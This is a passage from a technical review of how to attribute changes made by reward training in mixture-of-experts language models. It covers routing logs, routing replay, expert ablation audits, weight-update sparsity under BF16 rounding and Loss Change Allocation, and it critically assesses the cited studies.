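An expert's logged usage can rise because the training data changed, even if the router did not. Suppose the router always sends 60 per cent of arithmetic tokens and 10 per cent of all other tokens to expert 5. When arithmetic makes up a tenth of the data early in training, the expert receives 0.06 + 0.09, or 15 per cent, of all tokens. When the developers later raise arithmetic to half of the data, the expert's share more than doubles to 0.30 + 0.05, or 35 per cent.

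The preference ratio doesn't remove this problem. By Bayes' rule it equals the expert's share on arithmetic divided by its overall share, so in the same example it falls from 4.0 to 1.7. The expert seems busier judging by its overall share and less specialised judging by the ratio, but both changes come from the data. The remedy is to set aside a fixed collection of text, run every checkpoint on it, and report the share for each topic separately.

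Using the same text to compare checkpoints matters more when training on reward, because the model writes its own training text. If it learns to write longer derivations, experts that handle digits will receive more tokens even if the router sends each digit to the same experts as before. Developers can save a set of problems and answers and feed it to every checkpoint, instead of letting each one write new answers. They should also use the same software and numerical precision each time, since a change in either can alter which experts the router picks.

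Topics also differ in their vocabulary, so an expert that appears to specialize in arithmetic may actually specialize in common tokens. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) studied a small model whose early layers separated grammatical words such as "the" from other words. Grammatical words are also the most frequent, so they tested whether frequency explained the separation by comparing 15 pairs of grammatical and content words with similar frequencies. The router still separated the grammatical words from the content words in every layer. Context also affected routing, as the token "bank" went to largely different experts in a phrase about a river and a phrase about finance. A fixed collection should therefore contain the same words in several contexts.

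Each expert's share of tokens can stay the same while the routing changes, as when two tokens exchange experts between checkpoints. It is therefore better to save the expert chosen for each token and count how many choices match those at the starting checkpoint. Comparing only consecutive checkpoints can hide gradual change, because a router that keeps 99 per cent of its choices from each checkpoint to the next could still end up far from where it began.

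### When one expert acts and another learns

Training on reward can send a token's gradient to experts that did not produce that token. Typically one program, the inference engine, writes the answers, and another, the training engine, later runs the model over them to compute the update. The router selects experts again in the second run, and its selections may differ from those in the first.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate two sources of the difference. Write μ for the model as the inference engine runs it and π for the model as the training engine runs it. The ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of writing, which scales its gradient, splits into two factors:

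$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{new}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{wrote}})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{wrote}})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid e_{\text{old}})}$$

Here y_t is the token, and the earlier text is omitted to save space. e_wrote are the experts used to generate the token. e_old are the experts the training engine selects with the same weights, which can differ from e_wrote because the generation and training engines round numbers differently. e_new are the experts the training engine selects after some updates. Developers often split a large batch of answers into several updates, so the later updates use answers generated before the earlier ones changed the model.

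*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after each update to a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, roughly 10 per cent of the experts active on the same answer were different. If each layer uses eight experts per token, that is about 38 of the 384 selections for an average token.

Suppose expert 5 helped generate 100 digits in correct answers, but by the time of the update the router would send 10 of those digits to expert 2. Expert 2 then gets a gradient from 10 tokens it did not help generate, and expert 5 gets none from them. The update is still correct, because it is meant to make the current model more likely to write those digits, and the current model routes them to expert 2. However, an expert's activity in rewarded answers does not show that the reward changed its weights.

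The mismatch can also make a training run collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a mixture-of-experts run that collapsed at step 10, with the reward stuck near −0.95. The run used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same problem and applies the probability ratio token by token. A later 50-step GRPO run on the same model remained stable throughout, so changes in routing are not enough on their own to cause a collapse.

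One response, which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* proposes, is to use a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 4 because its experts changed, and the others have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is about 1.001. This steadies the size of the update, but the experts are still chosen again, so expert 2 can still learn from expert 5's digits.

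### Routing replay and its rivals

Routing replay instead records which experts were selected and makes the training engine use them again. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version called R3, which records the experts that the inference engine used to generate the answer. An older version, R2, records the experts that the training engine selected before the updates began. Only R3 guarantees that training updates the experts that generated the answer, since R2 can still send a gradient to an expert that the inference engine never used.

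*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses replay for this reason. The method adds noise to the routing so that the model uses unusual experts while it writes. Without replay, the router might select its usual experts during the update, and the unusual ones would not be trained on the result.

Reports conflict on whether replay improves training. The paper that introduced R3 calls the routing discrepancy between the two engines the primary source of instability and says that R3 consistently outperforms existing methods. Zheng and colleagues tested both versions of replay on a model with 30 billion parameters and found that the benefit depends on how stale the data is. With one update per batch of answers, R3 brought the engines closer together but did not improve accuracy. R2 did better with two updates, and R3 did better with four or eight. They suggest that the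 earlier tests of R3 were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and too easy, because they used higher numerical precision to generate the answers.

Their explanation is that replay keeps the probability ratios stable but trains the model on routes it would no longer take. There is no replay at deployment, so improving expert 5 helps little on digits that the router now sends to expert 2.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried two forms of replay on a small model and got no satisfactory gain in stability. They reduce the weight of tokens whose routing has shifted. For each token they compute

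$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell,k}\left|\log r_{\text{new}}^{(\ell,k)} - \log r_{\text{old}}^{(\ell,k)}\right|\right)$$

where L is the number of layers, K is the number of experts per token, and r is the router's score for each expert that was active under the old weights. If every score halves, γ is 0.5. If every score doubles, γ is also 0.5, so the penalty weakens learning on tokens where the router has moved towards an expert as much as on tokens where it has moved away. They set a minimum value for γ, because with a floor of 0.2 the affected tokens taught the model too little.

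On five mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 77.1 per cent, compared with 71.5 for GRPO and 76.4 for each of two methods that use a geometric mean. The lead over GRPO is substantial, but the 0.7-point lead over the other two could easily be noise. On one benchmark of 272 problems, the gap to the closer of the two is about four problems. In the training logs, the share of tokens with unchanged routing rose over time. This is expected as a run converges and its updates have less effect, so it isn't evidence that the experts had specialised.

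Jin and colleagues discard the answers whose routing has changed most, and leave the routes themselves unchanged. For each answer and layer, they compare the distribution of selections over experts when the answer was written with the distribution at the time of the update. The drift score is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the layers. It runs from 0 to 1, and they drop the 8 per cent of answers with the highest scores among answers of similar length. They combine this with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps large probability ratios. The table gives each method's best accuracy, in per cent, on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

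| Method | One update per 2,048 answers | Sixteen updates per 2,048 answers | Writing and training in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.7 | 53.4 | 63.4 |
| GRPO with R3 | 74.9 | 61.0 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with TIS | 80.0 | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| GRPO with TIS and drift filter | 78.5 | 77.0 | 71.2 |

The filter made little difference while the answers were fresh and helped more once they were stale, which is consistent with routing drift causing some of the damage. In the middle column, however, most of the recovery came from the cap on probability ratios, which doesn't use routing data. The drift score compares totals for a whole answer, so it also misses cases where tokens swap experts. It may be good enough for deciding which answers to drop, but an investigator who wants to know which experts learned needs each token's routing choices from both engines and a record of whether the run used replay.

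### Testing usage against removal

Even a perfect usage log can't tell us whether the most used experts matter most. Engmann and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on three trained models: OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses 4 of 60, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses 6 of 64. The last two also have shared experts that run on every token, and the researchers left these in place.

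They computed the four measures on Wikipedia text. For each measure in each of five layers per model, they sampled 200 token positions. At each position they ranked the active experts by the measure, set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero, and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose. They did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If the measure is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one.

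The result is given as Cohen's d, here the average difference between the two costs divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Each range in the table covers the five layers. The last row is a control that ranks the experts by their gate weight on that token instead of their average gate weight over the whole text.

| Ranking | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
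| Routing share | −0.071 to 0.066 | −0.131 to 0.111 | −0.039 to 0.163 |
| Mean gate weight | −0.095 to 0.072 | −0.006 to 0.129 | −0.070 to 0.097 |
| Activation size | −0.095 to 0.136 | 0.019 to 0.110 | 0.006 to 0.157 |
| Standard deviation of activation | −0.098 to 0.141 | 0.046 to 0.222 | 0.043 to 0.101 |
| Gate weight on that token | −0.114 to 0.231 | −0.031 to 0.124 | 0.068 to 0.098 |

With 60 combinations of measure and layer, some would look significant by chance, so Engmann and colleagues required p < 0.0025 on a t-test and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values. No combination passed, and every effect size (d) was below 0.23. In the control, the gate weight on that token gave d = 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, with p = 0.0013. They take this as proof that 200 positions were enough to detect a real signal.

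The control is weaker than it looks. The best of the 60 combinations, with d = 0.222 in Qwen's last layer, failed because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so it would also fail under an equally strict reading. The two effects are almost the same size, so it is hard to treat only the control as a real effect.

In Qwen and DeepSeek, activation size and its standard deviation also gave a positive d in every layer, for all 20 results. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, which is true of OLMoE but not of these results. The 20 results are not independent, since the measures are related and come from the same layers, but they fit a weak real effect at least as well as no effect. The safer conclusion is that any such effect is too small to be a useful guide to which active expert matters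 on a given token.

Redundancy explains much of this. In a further test on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the active experts at one layer in order of gate weight. In the five layers they tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by no more than 0.083 nats on average (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). An increase of that size lowers the probability of the right token by about 8 per cent. If almost any removal is harmless, every way of choosing what to remove will look good. In the last layer, however, removing two experts raised the average loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Even there the median increase was under 0.02, because the loss rose sharply on a minority of tokens and hardly at all on most. A small average increase can therefore hide the fact that an expert is essential for some tokens.

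Engmann and colleagues removed one expert at one position at a time, whereas pruning deletes experts everywhere and then retrains the model, so their audit doesn't show that pruning by usage fails. With 200 positions, the margins of error on d are about 0.14 either way, so they don't claim that the true effects are zero. All three models divide their work among many small experts, and usage may be more informative in models with a few large ones, such as Mixtral. The audit also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether a rise in usage during training goes with a rise in importance.

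### Experts with many unrelated jobs

In October 2026, Lasy and colleagues gave evidence that topics are usually the wrong units for describing an expert, which is a problem for logs organised by topic. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection and had a language model describe each feature. They then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

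Experts are more coherent than random sets of features, but far from having a single subject. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with one group if the expert had a single narrow subject and about 16.6 if the features had been assigned at random. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

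A single group is a demanding standard, though. With 50 groups for everything in the data, an expert that really specializes in medicine might have features in three of them, for anatomy, drugs and hospital records. The odd pairings are better evidence than the number of groups. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these pairings arise because subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. They add that load balancing may also contribute, since a batch dominated by one subject still has to be spread over all the experts.

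Descriptions built from these features also predict routing better than lists of an expert's top tokens. A language model that used the descriptions to guess where an expert would be active reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for the token lists. Guessing "active" every time would score 0.26. Even these descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained, so there is reason to doubt a label such as "the arithmetic expert".

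Other researchers have nonetheless found experts that look specialised. Lasy and colleagues discuss three such findings: developers could delete half of a model's experts and keep most of its ability to write code, some experts activate mainly on particular languages, and switching off a small set of experts can turn safety refusals on or off. They reply that each result shows that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that is often active on Spanish text may still be active mostly on other text.

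The strongest case for readable experts comes from Ternovtsii and Bilak, whose models have 8 layers with 1,024 experts each. Each expert is tiny, reading one direction in the model's internal activity and writing one other. They translated each expert's output into words and judged about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts to have a single clear topic, such as European capitals or words for order in time. About 65 per cent had moderately mixed meanings, even though the experts were so small and numerous.

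They then tested the labels by intervening on the router. Pushing it towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. Blocking that expert lowered their probability by 33.7 per cent on suitable prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23.2 per cent. Blocking an expert for numbers or for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.

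Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak comparison because the router picks only a few of 1,024 experts at a time, so a random one would seldom have been active. A fairer test would block another expert that was active on the same token. Ternovtsii and Bilak also warn that their models have only 76 to 84 million parameters and that the results may not carry over to larger ones with ordinary experts. Their findings are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues because an expert can matter for time words, and a small enough expert may do little else, while a typical expert in a larger model does many other things.

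### From usage to influence

Usage does enter into influence, as one factor of two. Removing an expert at a token where it is inactive changes nothing at that position. If we remove it at one position at a time and measure the effect there, its influence is therefore

$$I = s \times m$$

where s is its routing share on the fixed inputs and m is the average effect of removing it where it is active. Suppose that before training expert 5 has a share of 0.20 on arithmetic and removing it raises the loss by 0.10 nats where it is active, so that I is 0.020. After training its share is 0.40, but other experts have learned the same work and removal costs only 0.04. I is now 0.016. The expert's usage has doubled and its influence has fallen.

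If an expert's share is zero on the fixed inputs, it has no direct influence on how the system handles them, however much its weights have changed. The timing of changes in the log can also rule out explanations. If accuracy in arithmetic rises at step 2,000 and the router starts sending digits to expert 5 at step 5,000, the rerouting can't have caused the earlier gain. Such evidence is still scarce, and Lasy and colleagues leave tracking routing across checkpoints to future work.

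Balancing rules and changes in earlier layers can also raise s, so a rise doesn't show that training favoured the expert for what it does. The value of m can't be obtained from the log either, and in the audit by Engmann and colleagues, none of the four usage measures was a reliable substitute for it.

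## Attributing the change made by training

A usage log shows which components processed the tokens. Saved checkpoints contain the weights, so they can also be used to measure how far a component's weights moved, how much that movement lowered the loss, and how much the component contributed to the model's predictions before and after training.

Measuring how far a part's weights move, how much credit it gets for the fall in loss, and how much it contributes to predictions can give completely different results. When expert 5 is frozen but receives more digits, its weights don't change, so all the credit for the fall in loss goes to the router and the other trained parts. Yet the expert now contributes more to predictions in arithmetic. An expert's weights can also move a long way in a direction along which the loss is flat, without lowering the loss, and the expert may contribute no more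 than before.

### How far the weights moved

The crudest way to measure movement is to count the weights that changed. With θ⁰ for the weights before training, θ¹ for the weights after it and n for the number of weights, the share that stayed the same is

$$\text{share unchanged} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where the double bars with the subscript 0 stand for the number of nonzero entries.

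In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the share of weights that training left unchanged, across ten language models and seven training methods that use rewards or preferences. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, these methods left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, except in one model in the appendix, where the figure was 53 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, left 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

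Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, rather than to reward picking out a few important weights. A model that trains on text close to what it would write anyway needs only small updates. When they did supervised training on a model's own correct answers, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with fewer than 8 per cent when a preference method called DPO used answers unlike the model's own.

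Nearly every layer and weight matrix in each model also had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalisation layers, which rescale activity between the other parts and hardly changed. The "small subnetworks" of the title are therefore scattered weights rather than modules or circuits, and counting them does not narrow the search to an expert or an attention head.

Mukherjee and colleagues followed one training run more closely. It used PRIME, a method that rewards the steps of an answer as well as its result. By the end, about 20 per cent of the weights differed from their starting values. Another 8 per cent changed during training, but their updates cancelled out, and about 72 per cent never changed. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would make the 8 per cent look untouched.

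Runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, about 60.5 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. Even when the seed, data and method all differed, 59.1 per cent of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 per cent expected by chance.

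Finally, they repeated the training from the same start but let only the weights in the final subnetwork change. The weights matched those of the fully trained model in 94.0 per cent of cases with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME. Average test scores were slightly higher than the fully trained model's, at 41.9 compared with 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for PRIME.

This shows that the chosen weights were enough to reproduce the result. It doesn't show that the choice mattered, because no run used a random set of weights of the same size. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models are 100 per cent identical at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that tolerance is very loose. The learning rate peaked at 0.0000005, and an optimiser like Adam typically moves a weight by about that much per step, so a weight would need some 200 steps in one direction to move by 0.0001. The untrained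 starting model might pass the same test, but they give no figure for it.

### Changes too small to store

Rounding explains much of this apparent lack of change. Most of these models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that an update to a weight w is rounded away if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for training on reward, Adam would need about 26 steps in the same direction to reach it.

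The training code usually keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight (FP32), where the small updates accumulate. It rounds that copy to BF16 each time it runs the model. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models on mathematics with GRPO and compared consecutive steps. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the BF16 values stayed the same.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of that model's weights that changed per step of a GRPO run, for each number format used in the comparison.

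| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 uses more bits for precision and fewer for range, so it shows four times as many changes.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether routing confined the updates to a few experts. Over ten consecutive updates, 97.98 per cent of the experts' weight tensors changed every time, and only 0.46 per cent never changed. Checking whether an expert changed at all is therefore almost useless for finding the one that training reinforced.

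The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 adds another error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In the appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, a tolerance a thousand times smaller lowers the unchanged share from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent in one model and from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent in another, but barely changes it in a third. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality on a newer set of models. They found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after training on reward, and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Training on reward therefore still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it changes only 5 to 30 per cent of them no longer holds.

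Zhu and colleagues also reject the idea that the unchanged weights had zero gradients. When they raised the learning rate, so that more updates exceeded the rounding threshold, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. They cite a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues that found a similar result after storing the weights in 32 bits.

They argue, however, that rounding is only part of the explanation. The optimiser works in 32 bits, so small updates in a consistent direction should add up until the stored value changes. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model also concentrates the visible changes in particular places. As evidence, they compared five runs that started from one model but used different data and methods. In the layer they report, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, against 37 to 47 per cent expected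 by chance. In another model, they rotated the weights of two layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap between runs then fell to the chance level in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rounding would produce much of the same pattern. A large weight needs a large update before its stored value changes, and all runs from one starting model begin with the same large weights. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance would predict. Their rotation replaces each weight with a mixture of several, so it also changes which positions hold the small weights. A better test would compare runs only among weights of similar size, or compare the 32-bit copies. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the overlap reflects anything beyond weight size.

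The BF16 values are still the right ones to look at for behaviour, because the model runs on them. A hidden update has no effect on the model's answers until it crosses the threshold, so a stored weight that is the same before and after training cannot account for the change in behaviour. But that weight may have received a gradient at every step, so the 72 per cent of weights that stayed the same in the PRIME run are not weights that training ignored.

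### From movement to loss

The distance weights move also depends on how they are scaled. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. The same learning would then involve twice as much movement in the first layer and half as much in the second. Multiplying each movement by the slope of the loss removes this problem, because the slope halves when the weight doubles. The product is also in the units of the loss.

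Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced this calculation under the name Loss Change Allocation. It starts from the fact that the total change in loss between two points equals the slope added up along any path between them:

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \int_C \langle \nabla L(\theta),\, d\theta \rangle$$

Here θ₀ is the set of weights at the start, θ_T is the set after T steps, C is the path, and the angle brackets are a dot product, which multiplies the slope for each weight by that weight's movement and adds the results. Since the dot product is a sum over weights, the change in loss is too. For a single step of training,

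$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i A_{t,i}, \qquad A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big)$$

A weight with a negative A helped at that step, because its movement lowered the loss, and a weight with a positive A hurt. L is the loss over the whole training set, but the optimiser computed the step from one batch, so a weight can follow its batch gradient and still hurt.

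The sum is only approximate because the slope changes during the step. Take a single weight with loss θ², and suppose that a step carries it from 1 to −0.5. The slope at the start is 2 and the movement is −1.5, so the formula gives a fall of 3. The loss actually fell by 0.75, from 1 to 0.25. Lan and colleagues correct for this by replacing the starting slope with a weighted average of three:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\Big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + 4\,\nabla L\big(\tfrac{\theta_t + \theta_{t+1}}{2}\big) + \nabla L(\theta_{t+1})\Big)$$

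In the example, the three slopes are 2, 0.5 and −1, and their average with these weights is 0.5. Multiplying that average by −1.5 gives −0.75, which is the exact change. If the error for a step is still above 0.001, the method divides the step into shorter pieces and repeats the calculation.

This correction is essential in practice. In one of their image classifiers, a ResNet-20, the uncorrected sum overstated the fall in loss over the whole run by about 1,190 per cent. With the correction, the error was 0.03 per cent. Anyone who multiplies gradients by weight changes without it should at least check that the total matches the real change in loss.

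To get the figure for a module M, such as an expert, a router or a layer, one adds up the entries for its weights over all steps:

$$\mathrm{LCA}(M) = \sum_{t}\sum_{i \in M} A_{t,i}$$

If the modules cover the whole network without overlapping, the loss changes attributed to them add up to the total change in loss. The calculation also works for part of the data. Lan and colleagues did it separately for each class of image, and an investigator could do it for a fixed set of arithmetic problems to see which modules' parameter changes lowered the loss on those problems.

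### What the allocation can and cannot settle

The total credit is the same for every path, but how it is split among the weights depends on the path. For example, if the loss for the earlier chain of two weights a and b is 1 − ab, and both weights go from 0 to 1, the loss falls by 1. If a rises first, the slope of the loss with respect to a stays at zero because b is still zero, so a gets no credit and b gets all of it when it rises. If both rise together, each gets half. In a circuit, most of the credit can therefore go to whichever link developed last, even though the loss would not have fallen without the others.

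Lan and colleagues follow the path the optimiser took, so their allocation describes the run as it happened. An investigator with only two checkpoints can integrate along the straight line between them. The shares will still add up correctly but will not show the order in which the parts learned.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small change in the router's weights can make it select a different expert. The output then jumps, and the loss may jump too. The loss has no slope at a jump, so the integral misses it, even with shorter steps. The change in loss that the allocation leaves unexplained should be reported separately, because it could be large in a run with a lot of rerouting.

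The 2019 experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. Of the weights that had any effect, between 50 and 58 per cent helped at a typical step, and in the ResNet trained with ordinary gradient descent, 50.7 per cent did. Most weights helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the rest, so the improvement did not come from a small group of weights. On average, a weight in the ResNet reversed direction every 6.7 steps. An allocation for one step is therefore mostly noise, and only sums over many steps or many weights are very informative.

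Lan and colleagues also summed the contributions by layer. In ten runs of the ResNet with ordinary gradient descent, the movement of the first and last layers surprisingly raised the loss overall, while the movement of every other layer lowered it. They tried to prevent this increase by freezing each of the two layers at its random starting weights.

Freezing the first layer did not improve the network. The layer could no longer raise the loss, but the other layers, especially its neighbours, did less to lower it. Freezing the last layer did lower the final loss, on both training and test images. The neighbouring layers again did less to lower the loss, but the benefit of freezing the last layer outweighed this. Cutting the last layer's learning rate to a tenth worked about as well as freezing it.

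So two layers with the same sign in the allocation responded differently to the same intervention. The allocation divides up what happened in a particular run. It can't be used to work out what would have happened if one part had not changed, because the other parts would have learned differently. A positive figure also doesn't mean that a layer is harmful in the finished network. The network cannot do without the last layer, which produces the classification, even when that layer's weights are random.

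Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer hurt because it reacted too late to changes in the other layers. Their optimiser used momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, so each update relied on information that was on average nine steps old. When they reduced the last layer's momentum so that it used more recent information, its total moved steadily from hurting to helping, and nearby layers began to hurt instead. Changing the optimiser's settings can evidently make a layer gain or lose credit. The results also varied between networks. Every layer helped in the smaller digit classifiers, and no layer hurt in one of the photograph classifiers after a switch to Adam.

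Timing doesn't help tell the layers apart either. In one digit classifier, the three layers often made their largest contributions to a class of digit at exactly the same step. This happened 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. If the parts of a circuit learn simultaneously like this, you can't tell which one led from a record of when each part improved.

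The method's main computational demand is calculating the gradient on the whole training set, which it must do at least twice per step. Lan and colleagues called this tractable for small and medium models and suggested using a subset of the data for larger ones. For a language model, that means using a fixed sample of text, and the allocation then describes the loss on that sample only.

### How much a component contributes to predictions

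Contribution can be compared across checkpoints without following every step in between. In January 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, did this for two open models from the same laboratory. One was the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The other was OLMo, a dense model, which means that every token passes through all of its feed-forward weights. They used 906 factual and linguistic prompts, such as one that asks for the capital of a country, and scored individual neurons by

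$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

where w is the right answer, x is the vector that enters the layer, and output_v is what neuron v adds to it. If adding the neuron's output raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.11, the score is log 1.1, or about 0.095.

They then asked how concentrated the growth in these scores was. For each neuron i and checkpoint t, they took the gain since the previous checkpoint and set it to zero if the score had fallen:

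$$\Delta^+_{i,t} = \max\big(0,\; |I_{i,t}| - |I_{i,t-1}|\big), \qquad R_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top }1\%} \Delta^+_{i,t}}{\sum_{\text{all } i} \Delta^+_{i,t}}$$

On average, the top 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons accounted for 48.9 per cent of the gains in OLMoE and 26.4 per cent in OLMo. Wang and colleagues call the gains "positive updates" and conclude that training continually reinforces the same small core of neurons in OLMoE.

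These are gains in an importance score, although the wording suggests gradient updates. A neuron can have a large gain with no change in its own weights if the router gives its expert a larger gate value. The formula also uses absolute values, so a neuron that counts more strongly against the right answer after training, with a score that goes from −0.1 to −0.3, has a gain of 0.2.

The top 1 per cent also isn't a fixed group. At each checkpoint, it consists of the neurons with the largest gains since the previous one, so it is bound to have a disproportionate share of the gains. The average would still be 48.9 if a completely different 1 per cent led every time. The figure shows that gains in any one interval are very uneven, but not that they go to the same neurons from one interval to the next.

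Part of the difference between the models may also come from OLMoE's design rather than from anything it learned. For each token, 56 of the 64 experts in a layer are inactive, and their neurons contribute nothing. The top 1 per cent of all neurons is then the top 8 per cent of the active ones. OLMo has no inactive experts, so its top 1 per cent is a much more select group. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect, but would remove it only if the prompts used all the experts about equally.

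The overlap between checkpoints is better evidence for a lasting core. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their scores, not by their gains, and compared the top 1 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. Two random groups would overlap by about half a per cent. For OLMoE the overlap was 27 per cent after 70,000 steps, fell to 17.1 per cent at 200,000 and reached 44.2 per cent at 1.2 million. For OLMo it never rose above 10.2 per cent and fell to 4.9 per cent at 600,000.

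An overlap of 44.2 per cent means that about 61 per cent of one group is also in the other, so even late in training more than a third of OLMoE's most important neurons changed from one checkpoint to the next. The distribution of feed-forward importance over its layers was much steadier. Between 10,000 and 600,000 steps, it had an average correlation of 0.97 between checkpoints, compared with 0.54 in OLMo. An investigator who found that the same layers of OLMoE mattered throughout would be wrong to conclude that the same neurons inside them did too.

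### Checking the scores by removal

Wang and colleagues tested their ranking by ablation, masking the highest-scoring components. They measured how often the right answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens. The table gives the average fall in that rate, in per cent.

| Components masked | OLMoE | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring attention head | 0.06 | 16.46 |
| Ten highest-scoring attention heads | 9.44 | 50.43 |
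| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47 | 96.19 |

They conclude that knowledge is spread out in OLMoE and concentrated in a few fragile places in OLMo. The head counts lend this some support, because removing ten attention heads takes away a larger share of OLMoE's 256 than of OLMo's 1,024, yet harms OLMoE less.

A small fall can also mean that the ranking missed the components that matter. If the scores identify important heads less reliably in OLMoE, masking its highest-scoring heads would do little damage even if its knowledge were highly concentrated. Masking the same number of random components would show how much more damage masking the chosen ones does, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. It would be especially useful for OLMoE, where removing active experts from the early layers does so little damage.

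Even with that control, the experiment could not show that the mixture-of-experts design caused the difference. OLMo trained on a collection of text called Dolma. OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, from a mixture that included other web text and gave more weight to code and mathematics. OLMoE also has half as many layers and uses about 1.3 billion parameters per token, while OLMo uses all 7 billion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data as a possible confound. Another reason for caution is that both models have ordinary attention heads, yet they differ there almost as sharply as in the feed-forward neurons. Settling the question would require a pair of models trained on the same text in the same order.

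For the question of what training reinforced, a rise in this kind of score is closer to the point than a count of changed weights, because it concerns the effect on predictions. It still leaves open where the rise came from. In a mixture-of-experts layer, what a neuron adds is the product of three things:

$$\text{output}_v = g \cdot m \cdot v$$

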